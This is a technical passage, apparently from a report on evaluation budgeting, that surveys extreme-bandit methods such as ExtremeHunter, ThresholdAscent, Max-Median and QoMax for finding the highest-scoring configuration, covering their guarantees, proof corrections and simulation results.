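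4. If the method has found nothing at level i or above, its best score is at least qᵢ₋₁ short of 1, and qᵢ₋₁ is vastly larger than qᵢ. To match the oracle it has to make such a miss extremely unlikely, which takes about K × ln(1/qᵢ)/qᵢ runs, or K times the oracle's budget. The approximation improves at each level.
5. The delay holds on average over the K possible hiding places, so at every level at least one place causes it. If a random draw decides each place, every level has a chance of at least 1/K of delaying the method by the full factor. There is then a positive probability that this happens at infinitely many levels, so at least one fixed arrangement must make it happen.

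An equal split of K × n runs gives n runs to every configuration, including the one on which the single-configuration oracle would have used its n runs, and the additional runs can't lower the best score. The same argument applies to the other two oracles, because neither can give any configuration more than n runs. Rotating through the configurations therefore has a run ratio of at most K for every budget and every set of distributions with finite expected maxima. The theorem shows that no method has a better worst-case guarantee.

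The guarantee is expensive. An equal split over 50 configurations might need 1,000 runs to do as well as an oracle with 20 runs, which would cost $85,000 at AISI's price for a long attack run. Dropping half of the configurations would halve that cost, but an evaluator who doesn't know the distributions might drop the best one.

The theorem uses very strange distributions. Even with two configurations, the first three probabilities are 1 in 16, 1 in 65,536 and about 1 in 2 × 10⁴³, so no real search would get beyond the second level. Rezaei Balef, Vernade and Eggensperger (2025), in *Put CASH on Bandits*, reply that the theorem doesn't apply to the bounded scores they study. But the example with a single rare score requires only one configuration that works 1% of the time, and it produces the full factor of K at an ordinary budget. Nishihara and colleagues themselves warn against concluding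 that no method can do better in practice, but guaranteeing that a method will do better requires some assumption about the scores.

### Assumptions about the tail

The impossibility proof relies on ordinary scores giving no information about rare ones. If the tail of each configuration's score distribution follows a known family of curves, every run helps to estimate the curve, and those estimates can be used to identify the configuration likely to produce the highest scores. ExtremeHunter, Carpentier and Valko's method for nearly power-law tails, has a guarantee of this kind.

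Another useful assumption is that one configuration is eventually the best. Bhatt and colleagues call a configuration asymptotically dominating if, for all large n, the expected best score from n of its runs exceeds that of any other configuration by at least some fixed percentage. This rules out the endless changes of leader in the impossibility proof. For scores with no ceiling and a finite mean, they prove that regret vanishes in the strong sense if the tails are roughly exponential. If the tails are roughly power laws, regret vanishes in the weak sense, and also in the strong sense under a further condition on how closely the best configuration follows a power law.

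An evaluator may never reach this long run. Erratic dominates Steady by the definition above, yet Steady has the higher expected best for the first 27 runs. In an example from Kikkawa and Ohno, three configurations have normally distributed scores with means of 0, −1 and −15 and standard deviations of 0.1, 0.5 and 2. The second overtakes the first at just under 100 runs, but the third takes the lead only at around 10²⁰ runs. A method with a perfect long-run guarantee would eventually use the third configuration almost all the time, even though that configuration is not worth running on any realistic budget.

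David and Shimkin (2016), in *The Max K-Armed Bandit: PAC Lower Bounds and Efficient Algorithms*, give a guarantee for a finite number of runs. They assume that each configuration has an unknown ceiling, and that the searcher knows a function G such that each run has at least a G(ε) chance of scoring within ε of its configuration's ceiling. If the scores have a density of at least A near the ceiling, G(ε) = Aε. The goal is to stop with a score within ε of the highest ceiling, with probability at least 1 − δ. This is closer to an evaluator's question than regret is, because it measures the result against the highest score the system can reach instead of what an oracle would have found.

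Max-CB adds a bonus to each configuration's best score so far and runs the configuration with the highest total. The bonus allows for how far the configuration's ceiling may still be above that score. The probability that C runs of a configuration all fail to land within u of its ceiling is at most (1 − G(u))^C, so a large gap becomes implausible as C grows. When G(ε) = Aε, the bonus shrinks in proportion to 1/C. Max-CB stops when the configuration with the highest total has a bonus below ε.

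Let dₖ be the gap between configuration k's ceiling and the highest one, or ε if the gap is smaller than ε. As long as G is valid up to the largest of these distances, the expected number of runs for Max-CB is at most

K + Σ (L + ln(1/δ)) / G(dₖ), where L = 6 ln(K × (1 + ln(1/δ)/G(ε))).

They also prove that any method with the same guarantee needs an expected number of runs of at least

Σ ln(3/(20δ)) / (32 G(dₖ)),

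where this sum leaves out one of the best configurations. The lower bound requires δ below about 0.0075 and a G that is concave, meaning that its graph never bends upwards. The two bounds depend on the gaps in the same way, apart from a logarithmic factor and a large constant.

The proof of the lower bound uses a hidden score too. If a method has tried configuration k only a few times, someone could move a small part of that configuration's probability to just above the highest known ceiling, and the method would probably not detect the change. But the assumption about G sets a minimum size for that part, so a limited number of runs is enough to rule it out. *The Max K-Armed Bandit: A PAC Lower Bound and tighter Algorithms* (2015), an earlier version of the paper, points out that, surprisingly, the lower bound is larger when several configurations have nearly the highest ceiling, because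 a method has to use runs to find out which of them is best.

Whether Max-CB is worth using depends on the size of the problem. David and Shimkin compare it with choosing a configuration at random for every run. With 10,000 configurations, A = 0.01, ε = 0.0001 and δ = 0.001, random choice needs 6.9 × 10¹⁰ runs. If one ceiling is at 0.9 and all the others are at 0.1, Max-CB needs at most 3.52 × 10⁸ runs, about 200 times fewer. If all but one of the ceilings are at 0.9, the upper bound for Max-CB is 1.56 × 10¹² runs, over 20 times the number for random choice.

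At an evaluator's scale, the equal split has the better guarantee. Suppose there are ten configurations, A = 1, ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.005. An equal split reaches the goal with 106 runs per configuration, or 1,060 in all, because (1 − 0.05)^106 is below 0.005. The Max-CB bound is about 1,800 runs if one ceiling is 0.5 above the rest and about 9,400 if all the ceilings are equal. The lower bound with equal ceilings is only 19 runs, so a much better method could exist.

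The guarantee also depends on having the right G. If the true chance of landing near a ceiling is 10% lower than the searcher assumed, David and Shimkin's formula increases the guaranteed margin in this example from 0.05 to about 0.125. If the true chance is half what the searcher assumed, the margin is wider than the entire 0-to-1 scale, so the formula guarantees nothing. Halving the chance affects the equal split less. Its margin stays at 0.05, and its chance of failure rises from 0.5% to about 7%.

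### Learning a plan before the search

A related bound comes from research on training language models, where developers often let a model try a problem k times and score the best attempt, a measure called max@k. Poiani and colleagues study how many samples a learner needs to find, with probability at least 1 − δ, a plan for k attempts whose expected best score is within ε of the optimum. They prove that, in the worst case, this number grows in proportion to k/ε² × ln(1/δ), multiplied by factors for the size of the problem. One of their algorithms matches this rate when ε is small.

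To see where the k comes from, consider two choices that succeed with probabilities p and p + Δ. If p is about 1/k, all k attempts may well fail, so which choice is used matters. A difference Δ of about ε/k per attempt adds up to about ε over k attempts. Telling the two choices apart takes about p/Δ² × ln(1/δ) samples, which is k/ε² × ln(1/δ) for these values. For 100 attempts and ε = 0.1, that is about 10,000 × ln(1/δ) samples, ignoring constants.

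This bound doesn't change the factor K, which counts configurations, not attempts. It also applies to a different problem, because the learner uses its samples only to choose a plan, whereas in an extreme bandit every run can produce the best result. For an evaluator, the bound is a reason not to run many preliminary tests to find the ideal plan. In the worst case, learning how best to allocate 100 runs takes many times more than 100 runs, and an evaluator who could do that many would do better to count them all as part of the search.

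## How do methods built for heavy tails choose the next run?

The first max k-armed methods assumed an exact formula for the distribution of scores so that they could forecast rare scores from ordinary ones. Carpentier and Valko's ExtremeHunter assumes only that each tail is close to a power law at high scores, but it needs many runs to use this weaker assumption.

### Methods that assume an exact formula

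The first rule for choosing the next run comes from Cicirello's doctoral thesis, *Boosting Stochastic Problem Solvers Through Online Self-Analysis of Performance* (2003). Its search program, QD-BEACON, estimates how good each heuristic's solutions tend to be and uses the estimates to divide the restarts among the heuristics. Two years later, Cicirello and Smith showed that, under certain assumptions, the best policy is to give the configuration that looks best a number of runs that grows double-exponentially relative to the number given to the others.

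They achieve this rate by choosing the next configuration at random, with configuration k's probability proportional to exp(vₖ/T). Here vₖ is the configuration's estimated value, and the "temperature" T falls exponentially during the search. When two estimates differ by g, the odds in favour of the higher one are exp(g/T). Since 1/T grows exponentially, the odds grow as the exponential of an exponential. For example, if g stays at 0.1, and T starts at 1 and halves every ten runs, the odds are 1.2 to 1 after 10 runs, 5 to 1 after 40, 600 to 1 after 60 and about 360,000 to 1 after 70.

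In Cicirello and Smith's tests on two kinds of scheduling problem, this rate did better than faster and slower ones, but a later test was less favourable. *A Simple Distribution-Free Approach to the Max k-Armed Bandit Problem* (Streeter and Smith, 2006) started with 540 scheduling problems and discarded the easy ones, in which the strongest heuristic found its best schedule in more than 1% of 10,000 runs. On the remaining 169 problems, with 10,000 runs each, QD-BEACON had a total regret of 609, compared with 345 for an equal split and 188 for ThresholdAscent, which does not model the tail. QD-BEACON usually settled on one heuristic after at most 10 to 20 runs of each. If a heuristic produces its best schedule in 1% of runs, 20 runs miss it 82% of the time, so QD-BEACON often chose before it had seen the heuristics' best schedules.

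A good enough model of the scores could still make an early choice safe. The version of QD-BEACON in this test used the generalised extreme value (GEV) distribution, which combines the three limiting shapes in one formula:

P(score ≤ x) = exp(−(1 + ξ(x − μ)/σ)^(−1/ξ)).

Here μ sets the location, σ the spread and ξ the shape of the tail. A positive ξ gives a heavy tail with α = 1/ξ, a negative ξ gives a ceiling, and the formula approaches the Gumbel shape as ξ approaches 0. By the limit theorem, the best of many runs approximately follows such a distribution, but the model applies the formula to single runs. This is reasonable if each run is itself the best of many internal attempts, but otherwise may be badly wrong. When Streeter and Smith fitted the formula to one heuristic's scores, it matched the whole distribution on one problem but greatly overestimated the chance of very high scores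 on another.

The same pair had also used the GEV assumption to prove a guarantee. In Streeter and Smith's *An Asymptotically Optimal Algorithm for the Max k-Armed Bandit Problem* (2006), the number of runs needed to find, with probability at least 1 − δ, a configuration whose expected best in n runs is within ε of the highest is of order

K × ln(K/δ) × (ln n)² / ε².

The Gumbel case shows where the squared logarithm can come from. The expected best of n Gumbel scores is μ + σ(ln n + 0.577), so any error in the estimate of σ is multiplied by about ln n. Forecasting the best score to within ε therefore requires an estimate of σ that is accurate to within about ε/ln n. The error of an estimate usually shrinks with the square root of the number of runs, so this takes about (ln n/ε)² runs. With a power-law tail, the best score grows as a power of n, and so does the error in forecasting it.

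With ten configurations, δ = 0.05 and n = 10,000, the expression comes to about 4,500 runs for ε = 1 and 18,000 for ε = 0.5, ignoring constants. The first is almost half the budget, and the second exceeds it. But (ln n)² grows much more slowly than n, so with a large enough budget, the search for the right configuration takes a negligible share of the runs. Streeter and Smith's strategy therefore meets the strong standard, under which the regret tends to 0.

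### How ExtremeHunter forecasts the best score

Carpentier and Valko object that real scores are unlikely to follow an exact formula. They use a *second-order Pareto condition* instead, which limits how far a tail may depart from a power law. For every x ≥ 0, the chance of exceeding x must satisfy

|P(score > x) − Cx^(−α)| ≤ C′x^(−α(1+β)).

The parameter β controls how quickly the tail approaches a power law. Suppose α = 2 and C = C′ = 1. At x = 10, the pure power law gives a 1% chance of a higher score. The true chance can differ from that figure by at most a hundredth of it if β = 1, but by up to 63 hundredths if β = 0.1. An exact power law corresponds to β = ∞.

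Exponentially distributed scores and scores with a ceiling don't meet the condition, because their chance of exceeding x falls faster than any power of x. Rezaei Balef and colleagues designed a different method for such scores.

The searcher has to supply a number β₀ that is no larger than any configuration's β. Carpentier and Valko cite a proof that nobody can reliably learn β from the scores, so β₀ has to come from outside knowledge or a guess. The method also requires the budget n in advance.

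ExtremeHunter first runs every configuration N times, however poor its scores are. It then estimates α for each configuration by comparing how many scores exceed two thresholds:

estimated α = ln(number of scores above e^r / number of scores above e^(r+1)).

This works because, under a power law, multiplying the threshold by e divides the chance of a score above it by e^α. The choice of r is a compromise because thresholds that are too low fall in a part of the distribution that doesn't yet follow the power law, while thresholds that are too high leave too few scores above them to count.

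For example, suppose 45 of a configuration's 200 scores are above 2.7 and 10 are above 7.4. The estimated α is ln(45/10), or about 1.5. With C = 1, the forecast for the best of 10,000 runs is about 1,200. If 13 scores had been above 7.4, the estimated α would have been 1.24 and the forecast about 7,900. With only 7, the forecast would have been about 270. A count of about ten often varies by three through chance, so ExtremeHunter can't rely on the estimate alone.

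To estimate C after m runs, the method finds the share of scores at or above m^(1/(α(2β₀+1))), using its estimate of α, and multiplies that share by m^(1/(2β₀+1)). With 1,000 runs, α = 2 and β₀ = 1, the threshold is about 3.2. A score drawn from a power law exceeds this threshold with probability C/10, so multiplying the share by 10 gives an estimate of C.

ExtremeHunter then calculates a margin of error for each estimate. For 1/α, the margin after m runs is

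w₁ = D × √ln(1/δ) × m^(−β₀/(2β₀+1)),

where D is a constant that depends on the unknown distribution. The margin for C, w₂, shrinks at the same rate apart from logarithms. With β₀ = 1, halving w₁ takes eight times as many runs, whereas halving the usual error of an average takes only four times as many.

With three configurations and 10,000 runs, the chance of error δ is about 10⁻⁴². Carpentier and Valko need δ to be this small because, when α = 1.1, the top 5% of searches account for about 80% of the expected best result. A method that went wrong in exactly those searches would lose most of that result.

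The last step puts the estimates into the formula for the expected best of n heavy-tailed scores, with each margin added:

index = ((estimated C + w₂) × n)^(h + w₁) × Γ(1 − h − w₁), where h is the estimate of 1/α.

The configuration with the highest index gets the next run. If h + w₁ reaches 1, the index is infinite, because α could still be 1 or less given the data so far. The margins work like the bonus in Max-CB in that they shrink with more runs, and the index then falls unless the tail is heavy. Bandit researchers call this approach optimism in the face of uncertainty.

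### The guarantee and the cost of the forced runs

Carpentier and Valko's guarantee applies when every α is above 1 and the budget exceeds a minimum that depends on the unknown distributions. Let α* be the tail index of the best configuration. They state that the regret, as a fraction of the oracle's expected best, is at most a constant times

K(ln n)^((2β₀+1)/β₀)/n + n^(−(1−1/α*) ln n) + n^(−β₀/((β₀+1)α*)).

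The first term covers runs of inferior configurations, and the second covers the small chance that the margins of error are wrong. The third covers the error from treating the best configuration's tail as an exact power law, and it is the largest term for very large budgets. Ignoring constants, with β₀ = 1 and n = 10,000, the third term is 0.1 for α* = 2 and about 0.015 for α* = 1.1.

A heavier tail therefore seems to make the problem easier, and Carpentier and Valko say this is because a very heavy tail is easier to recognise. The α* in the third term comes from a different part of their argument. Their proof uses the power law only above a cutoff that grows like n^(1/((1+β₀)α*)), while the best score grows like n^(1/α*). With β₀ = 1 and 10,000 runs, these expressions equal 10 and 100 for α* = 2, and about 66 and 4,300 for α* = 1.1. The best score is therefore much further above the range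 where the approximation might fail when the tail is heavier.

The first term is more of a problem, and the exponent in the theorem is wrong. The proof requires N to grow like (ln n)^(2(2β₀+1)/β₀) and adds KN/n to the regret, so the power of the logarithm should be twice what the theorem states. With β₀ = 1, it is 6 instead of 3. *Max K-armed bandit* (Achab, Clémençon and colleagues, 2017) uses the larger exponent in its version of the bound.

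The sixth power comes from having to estimate an exponent. The forecast contains n^(1/α), so an error of w₁ in 1/α multiplies the forecast by n^w₁. To keep this factor small, w₁ has to be smaller than about 1/ln n. With the strict δ, w₁ scales roughly as m^(−1/3) × ln n, so m must be at least about (ln n)⁶.

At n = 10,000, (ln n)⁶ is about 610,000 runs for each configuration, or 61 times the whole budget. Without a favourable constant, a single configuration would need a budget of at least about 24 million runs to complete its forced runs, and ten configurations would need about 720 million.

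The constant could be much smaller than 1. In a simulation by Achab and colleagues with three configurations and 100,000 runs, about 7,000 runs in total were forced, which implies a constant of about 0.001. The table uses that value for ten configurations.

| Budget n | (ln n)⁶ | Forced runs per configuration, constant 0.001 | Share of the budget for ten configurations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 109,000 | 109 | 109% |
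| 10,000 | 610,000 | 610 | 61% |
| 100,000 | 2,330,000 | 2,330 | 23% |
| 1,000,000 | 6,950,000 | 6,950 | 7% |

An evaluator can't simply adopt this constant, because it depends on every configuration's α, β and C. A larger β₀ would reduce the number of forced runs, but the exponent only falls to 4 even for exact power laws, which gives about 7,200 runs per configuration at n = 10,000, ignoring constant factors. With β₀ = 0.5, the exponent rises to 8.

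### Does a heavier tail really help?

Achab and colleagues removed the third term in its original form. Carpentier and Valko had allowed for an error as large as the cutoff itself. But the best of n runs almost never falls below the cutoff. Achab and colleagues bound the chance by an exponential in −n^(β/(β+1)), so the error from that range soon becomes negligible. Their new bound on the regret, measured in points, is of order

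(ln n)^(2(2β₀+1)/β₀) × n^(−(1−1/α*)) + n^(−(β₀−1/α*)).

When β₀ = 1 and α* = 2, the old bound grows like n^(1/4), while the new one tends to 0. ExtremeHunter therefore meets the strong standard when β₀ is at least 1, although the original analysis proved only that it meets the weak one.

Dividing the new bound by n^(1/α*) gives the regret as a fraction of the oracle's expected best. For β₀ = 1, this fraction is of order (ln n)⁶/n + 1/n, and the exponents no longer depend on α*. The apparent advantage in rate of a heavier tail therefore came from a loose step in the earlier proof. A heavy tail may still be easier to recognise, but that affects only the constants and the budget at which the guarantee starts.

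Measured in points, regret shrinks more slowly when the tail is heavier. Ignoring logarithms, a thousandfold larger budget divides the regret's main term by about 32 when α* = 2 and by less than 2 when α* = 1.1. Wasted runs also reduce the expected best more when the tail is heavier. Losing 10% of the runs lowers it by about 5% when α* = 2 and by about 9% when α* = 1.1.

Tails with α close to 1 can also increase the number of forced runs. Besides the requirement that leads to (ln n)⁶, Carpentier and Valko need N to exceed

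(2D ln n/(1 − 1/α))³

for the smallest α, when β₀ = 1. If D stays the same, going from α = 2 to α = 1.1 multiplies this minimum by 166. At n = 10,000 it becomes the stricter of the two requirements once α falls below about 1.12. At α = 1 the formula breaks down.

The forced runs do increase these algorithms' regret, and a better proof can't remove that increase from the bound. Achab and colleagues prove that when β₀ is at least 1 and the other tails are much lighter than the best one, the regret is also at least of order (ln n)^(2(2β₀+1)/β₀) × n^(−(1−1/α*)). For α* = 1.5, "much lighter" means that every other α is above 9. A method with fewer forced runs might still do better.

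### Deciding once, or counting only high scores

Achab and colleagues also show that, if the budget is large enough and ExtremeHunter's margins of error are right, ExtremeHunter runs only the best configuration after the forced runs. This allows a simpler method, ExtremeETC (for "explore then commit"). It runs every configuration N times, calculates each index once, and uses all the remaining runs on the configuration with the highest index.

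ExtremeETC has the same regret bound as ExtremeHunter and needs much less computation, because ExtremeHunter updates its estimates after every run and its computing time grows like n². The difference in computation hardly matters to an evaluator whose runs cost $85 each, who might prefer to keep updating because ExtremeETC can't correct a wrong choice after the forced runs. The shared regret bound applies only to budgets large enough to make such a mistake extremely unlikely.

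The result also assumes that the configuration with the smallest α has the highest expected best, which may be true only with a very large budget. Suppose one configuration has α = 2 and C = 1, and another has α = 1.5 and C = 0.01. The second has the heavier tail, but its expected best doesn't exceed the first's until about 8.4 million runs. ExtremeHunter's index includes C and n, so with accurate estimates it would choose the first configuration on a smaller budget.

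Achab and colleagues' second idea is to turn the search into an ordinary bandit problem. They choose a high threshold u and replace every score at or below u with 0. If u is high enough, the configuration with the heaviest tail has the highest average new score, so a method that maximises the total will favour it. They apply this to three simulated configurations with exact power-law tails. The last column of the table shows the averages for u = 11, close to the value they used.

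| Configuration | α | Average score | Expected best of 100,000 runs | Average with scores up to 11 replaced by 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15 | 3.7 | 7.7 | Below 0.001 |
| 2 | 1.5 | 3.0 | 5,800 | 0.90 |
| 3 | 10 | 3.5 | 11 | Below 0.001 |

The second configuration has the lowest ordinary average but by far the highest average after the change. Only about one in 36 of its runs scores above 11, so the method learns little from most runs.

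For the modified problem, Achab and colleagues use Robust UCB, an ordinary bandit method for heavy-tailed rewards. It leaves extremely large scores out of its averages so that one huge result can't dominate the comparison, and it adds a bonus for uncertainty. In expectation, it runs each inferior configuration only on the order of ln n times. Ignoring constants, ln n is about 9 at n = 10,000, compared with about 610,000 for (ln n)⁶.

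This efficiency depends on information that a searcher rarely has. The safe value of u depends on the values of C and on the difference between the two smallest values of α, which describe the tails the search is meant to find. Robust UCB also needs a known upper bound on the average of the scores raised to a power slightly above 1. Achab and colleagues acknowledge that choosing u from the data is difficult. They prove a bound on how often this approach chooses the wrong configuration, but not on its extreme regret.

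### What the experiments found

Carpentier and Valko compared ExtremeHunter with ThresholdAscent and with UCB, a standard method for ordinary bandits that chooses the configuration with the highest average score plus a bonus for uncertainty. They used budgets of up to 10,000 runs and set β₀ = 1. They don't give the number of forced runs, but it must have been far below (ln n)⁶, because several configurations had to share at most 10,000 runs.

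The first test used three configurations whose scores followed exact power laws with α = 5, 1.1 and 2. Their average scores were 1.25, 11 and 2, so the configuration with the heaviest tail (α = 1.1) also had the highest average. UCB found it earlier than ExtremeHunter because estimating averages was enough here, and ExtremeHunter used extra runs to estimate tails. ThresholdAscent didn't always find the right configuration within 10,000 runs, perhaps because it rounds scores to fixed steps.

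Carpentier and Valko designed their second test so that the configuration with the heaviest tail did not have the highest average. Two configurations followed exact power laws, with α = 1.5 and α = 3. The third scored 0 in 80% of runs and otherwise followed a power law with α = 1.1. Its average is 2.2, lower than the 3 of the configuration with α = 1.5, but its expected best score in 10,000 runs is about 10,500, compared with about 1,240 for that configuration. UCB eventually concentrated on the configuration with the higher average and had the highest regret. ExtremeHunter had the lowest regret, and ThresholdAscent was in between.

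The difference is smaller in a typical search. The median best score over 10,000 runs is about 1,400 for the configuration with α = 1.1 and about 590 for the one with α = 1.5. The measurements are also noisy, because the best score has infinite variance when α = 1.1. Carpentier and Valko averaged 1,000 simulations in the first test, and even that average can change considerably when the experiment is repeated.

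Their third test used real network traffic from five company laptops. Each run counted the new connections one laptop started in four seconds, and the aim was to find the largest burst. Carpentier and Valko again report lower regret for ExtremeHunter than for the other two methods. This is better evidence that the approach can work when scores only roughly follow a power law, although it comes from one set of five laptops.

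Achab and colleagues tested ExtremeETC on the three configurations in the table above, in 1,000 simulations of 100,000 runs each. After about 7,000 forced runs, its regret fell at almost exactly the predicted rate of n^(−1/3). The forced runs of the two inferior configurations left its expected best result about 3% below the oracle's, while choosing at random every time would leave it about 52% below.

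The test confirms the predicted rate, but the best configuration was very easy to identify. Its expected best score was about 500 times that of the second-best configuration. A searcher who ran each configuration only 100 times and kept the one with the highest single score would choose correctly more than 99% of the time, after 300 runs instead of 7,000.

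## What can be done with weaker assumptions about the tail?

ExtremeHunter works only if the scores nearly follow a power law and the searcher can specify how closely they follow it. Other methods compare configurations by counting or ranking the high scores each one has produced. They don't fit a curve to the scores, so a searcher can use them without knowing the shape of the tail. They still require the scores seen so far to be related in some way to the higher ones still to come.

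### Counting scores above a rising threshold

ThresholdAscent, by Streeter and Smith, treats every score as a hit or a miss. A hit is a score above a threshold T, which starts at 0. The searcher supplies the budget n, an acceptable chance of error δ, and a number s that controls how high the threshold climbs. Scores must lie between 0 and 1. Before each run, the method

1. raises T in small steps until fewer than s of the scores so far are above it
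2. works out the share h of each configuration's runs that are hits, and adds a margin for uncertainty
3. runs the configuration with the highest total.

For a configuration with m runs, the total is

h + (L + √(2mhL + L²))/m, where L = ln(2nK/δ).

If s = 1, each new record becomes the threshold, so no run ever counts as a hit and the method becomes an equal split. A larger s gives the method more hits to compare, but they come from a less extreme part of the tail.

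Streeter and Smith expect the method to work well if the configuration most likely to beat some fairly low threshold is also the most likely to beat every higher one, by a ratio that grows with the threshold. One of their scheduling problems partly breaks this condition. One heuristic did about as well as the best one up to a score of about 0.9 but never scored higher, so counting scores above a lower threshold could hardly distinguish the two.

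Across 169 problems, ThresholdAscent found the best known schedule 72% of the time, compared with 56% for an equal split and 68% for the strongest single heuristic. But the equal split had slightly less total regret than that heuristic, because different heuristics are best on different problems.

The margin for uncertainty sends many runs to weaker configurations. With three configurations, n = 50,000, s = 100 and δ = 0.1, L is 14.9. Once only the best configuration produces hits, its total is about 170 divided by its number of runs. Each of the others has no hits and a total of 2L, or about 30, divided by its number of runs. The method keeps these totals level, so the best configuration gets 74% of the runs. *Efficient Algorithms for Extreme Bandits* (Baudry, Russac and Kaufmann, 2022) reports the same share from a simulation with these settings. A larger budget doesn't raise this share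 unless s grows too. With 200 runs, five configurations and s = 10, the same calculation gives the best configuration at most 31% of the runs, compared with 20% under an equal split.

### Comparing equal numbers of runs

A configuration with 500 runs will usually have a higher best score than one with 20 runs, even if the two are equally good. Max-Median, by Bhatt and colleagues, corrects for this by estimating each configuration's typical best score in m runs, where m is the number of runs of the least-used configuration. To get this estimate, one could list every possible group of m runs from a configuration, find the best score in each group, and take the median of those scores.

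Listing all the groups would take too long, so Max-Median uses a nearby value, the configuration's (N/m)-th highest score, rounding N/m up. With m = 20, it uses the fifth-highest score for a configuration with 100 runs and the highest score for one with 20 runs. The method usually runs the configuration with the highest value, but at run t it picks one at random with a small probability εₜ. These probabilities are the only input, and Bhatt and colleagues set them to εₜ = 1/(t + 1) in their experiments.

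With twenty configurations and 50,000 runs, that setting produces only about eight random runs, so some configurations may never get a second run. As long as any configuration has had only one run, m is 1 and Max-Median favours the configuration whose lowest score is highest. This happened when Baudry and colleagues simulated twenty configurations with normal scores, equal means and different spreads. Max-Median settled early on the configuration with the smallest spread and almost never ran the one with the largest. Bhatt and colleagues had reported that Max-Median did best in the same test with 5,000 runs, and Baudry and colleagues could not explain the difference.

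Baudry and colleagues also found a possible mistake in the proof that the best configuration eventually has the highest value. At one step, the proof appears to use m where it should use the number of runs divided by m. With that change, the bound on the chance of a misleading value no longer shrinks fast enough for the argument to work. The guarantees for Max-Median depend on this proof, though they may still be true.

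A variant by Bhatt and colleagues has a proof that avoids the step. It replaces m with a smaller quantity, such as √m/ln m, and so uses a score further down each list. If m = 100, it evaluates a configuration with 1,000 runs by its 461st-highest score, which gives very little information about the tail.

### Splitting the runs into batches

Baudry and colleagues' estimator, QoMax (for "quantile of maxima"), divides a configuration's runs into b batches of r runs each, finds the best score in each batch, and takes the q-th quantile of those best scores. They recommend the median, q = 1/2, for most problems.

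Suppose we run configuration A thirty times, in three batches of ten, and the batch maxima are 7, 9 and 40. Configuration B's maxima are 11, 12 and 14. A has the highest score overall, but its median maximum of 9 is lower than B's 12, so QoMax ranks B higher.

Ignoring the 40 is right if it came from a fault in the grader, and can be right even if the score is genuine, because with heavy tails the highest score is mostly luck. If two configurations have exact power-law tails with α = 1.1 and α = 1.3, and each is run 1,000 times, the one with the lighter tail (α = 1.3) has the higher best score about 23% of the time. Ten times as many runs reduce this only to about 16.5%. If the searcher instead splits each configuration's 1,000 runs into 100 batches of ten, takes the best score in each batch, and compares the medians of these best scores, the configuration with the lighter tail has the higher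 median only about 1% of the time. Baudry and colleagues prove that the chance of a wrong comparison falls exponentially with the number of batches, provided that each batch is large enough.

But suppose A really does score 40 in 4% of its runs. Only about a third of its batches will contain a 40, so with many batches the median will almost never show one, though another hundred runs of A would have a 98% chance of producing at least one. In this case QoMax discards the result the evaluator is looking for, and adding more batches makes this mistake more likely. Longer batches would help, because a kind of result shows up in the median only if it occurs in more than about 0.69/r of the runs, or 7% for batches of ten. Raising q to 0.9 lowers this limit to about 0.105/r, or 1%.

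QoMax-ETC, like ExtremeETC, chooses a configuration only once, after running every configuration b × r times. Baudry and colleagues recommend b = (ln n)² and r = ln n, or about (ln n)³ runs of each configuration. When n = 10,000, that is roughly 780 runs each, so ten configurations would use 78% of the budget before the choice. When n = 1,000, it is roughly 330 runs each, so even three configurations would use almost the whole budget.

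QoMax-SDA updates its choice as it goes and doesn't need to know n. It works in rounds:

1. The configuration whose batches are longest becomes the leader.
2. Each of the others challenges the leader. The method compares the challenger's QoMax with the leader's, using the same number of batches and the same batch length for both, and takes the leader's most recent runs.
3. Every challenger that wins gets more runs, as does any whose batches are shorter than a slowly rising minimum. If there are none, the leader gets them.
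4. More runs means one more in each existing batch, plus new batches as the old ones grow longer.

With the recommended settings, every configuration must have had about 140 runs by round 1,000. An inferior configuration that leads early by luck can lose the lead later, which can't happen with QoMax-ETC.

Both methods need little memory. QoMax-SDA deletes a score once a later run in the same batch beats it, because that score can never matter again. After N runs, a batch holds on average 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/N scores, or about 11 for 50,000 runs. ExtremeHunter and Max-Median keep every score.

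### What the guarantees require

The table shows whether the papers prove weak or strong vanishing regret for each method. Weak means that the ratio of the method's expected best to the oracle's tends to 1, and strong means that the difference between them tends to 0.

| Method | Exponential tails | Power-law tails with α above 1 | Dominance alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| ThresholdAscent | Nothing proved | Nothing proved | Nothing proved |
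| Max-Median (proof in doubt) | Strong | Weak, or strong under an extra condition | Nothing proved |
| QoMax-ETC | Strong | Strong | Strong |
| QoMax-SDA | Strong | Weak | Nothing proved |

ThresholdAscent probably can't achieve even the weak form for power-law tails if s is fixed. A method that gives 74% of its runs to a configuration with α = 2 gets only about 86% of the oracle's expected best, however large the budget.

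Max-Median has the extra condition that the best configuration's tail must approach a power law quickly enough (β above 1/α, in ExtremeHunter's notation). ExtremeHunter's strong guarantee requires something similar of every configuration. Max-Median also needs more random runs than 1/(t + 1) provides to reach the strong form.

In the last column, one configuration dominates another in Baudry and colleagues' sense if, for every score above some threshold, it is at least a fixed percentage more likely to exceed that score. This requirement is weaker than Bhatt and colleagues', which compares expected best scores. Suppose two configurations have normally distributed scores with the same standard deviation and means of 0 and 1. The second one's expected best score is always exactly one point higher, so the ratio of their expected best scores tends to 1 as the number of samples grows, and neither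 dominates in Bhatt and colleagues' sense. But the second one's chance of exceeding a score, relative to the first one's, keeps growing as that score rises, so it dominates in Baudry and colleagues' sense.

QoMax-ETC also assumes that losing a few runs barely changes the best configuration's expected maximum, which is true of normal, exponential and power-law scores with α above 1. Its guarantee holds only when the batches are longer than a threshold that depends on the unknown distributions. Batches of three runs are long enough for two exact power laws with α = 1.5 and α = 2, but other pairs may require batches a hundred times longer.

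### How the methods compare in simulations

Baudry and colleagues simulated 10,000 searches for each method and problem, with budgets from 1,000 to 50,000 runs. The table gives the average share of 50,000 runs that went to the configuration with the dominant tail.

| Method | Five power laws | Ten exponentials | Twenty normals | Three, with a rare heavy tail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal split | 20% | 10% | 5% | 33% |
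| ThresholdAscent | 53% | 27% | 18% | 43% |
| Max-Median | 72% | 59% | 0% | 1% |
| ExtremeHunter | 79% | 15% | 14% | 87% |
| QoMax-ETC, q = 0.5 | 89% | 73% | 48% | 3% |
| QoMax-SDA, q = 0.5 | 92% | 81% | 76% | 14% |
| QoMax-SDA, q = 0.9 | 93% | 80% | 84% | 36% |

The searches behind Max-Median's 72% in the first column had very uneven results. In at least a quarter of them, Max-Median ran the best configuration fewer than 35 times. QoMax-SDA with q = 0.5 ran the best configuration at least 20,000 times in 99% of searches.

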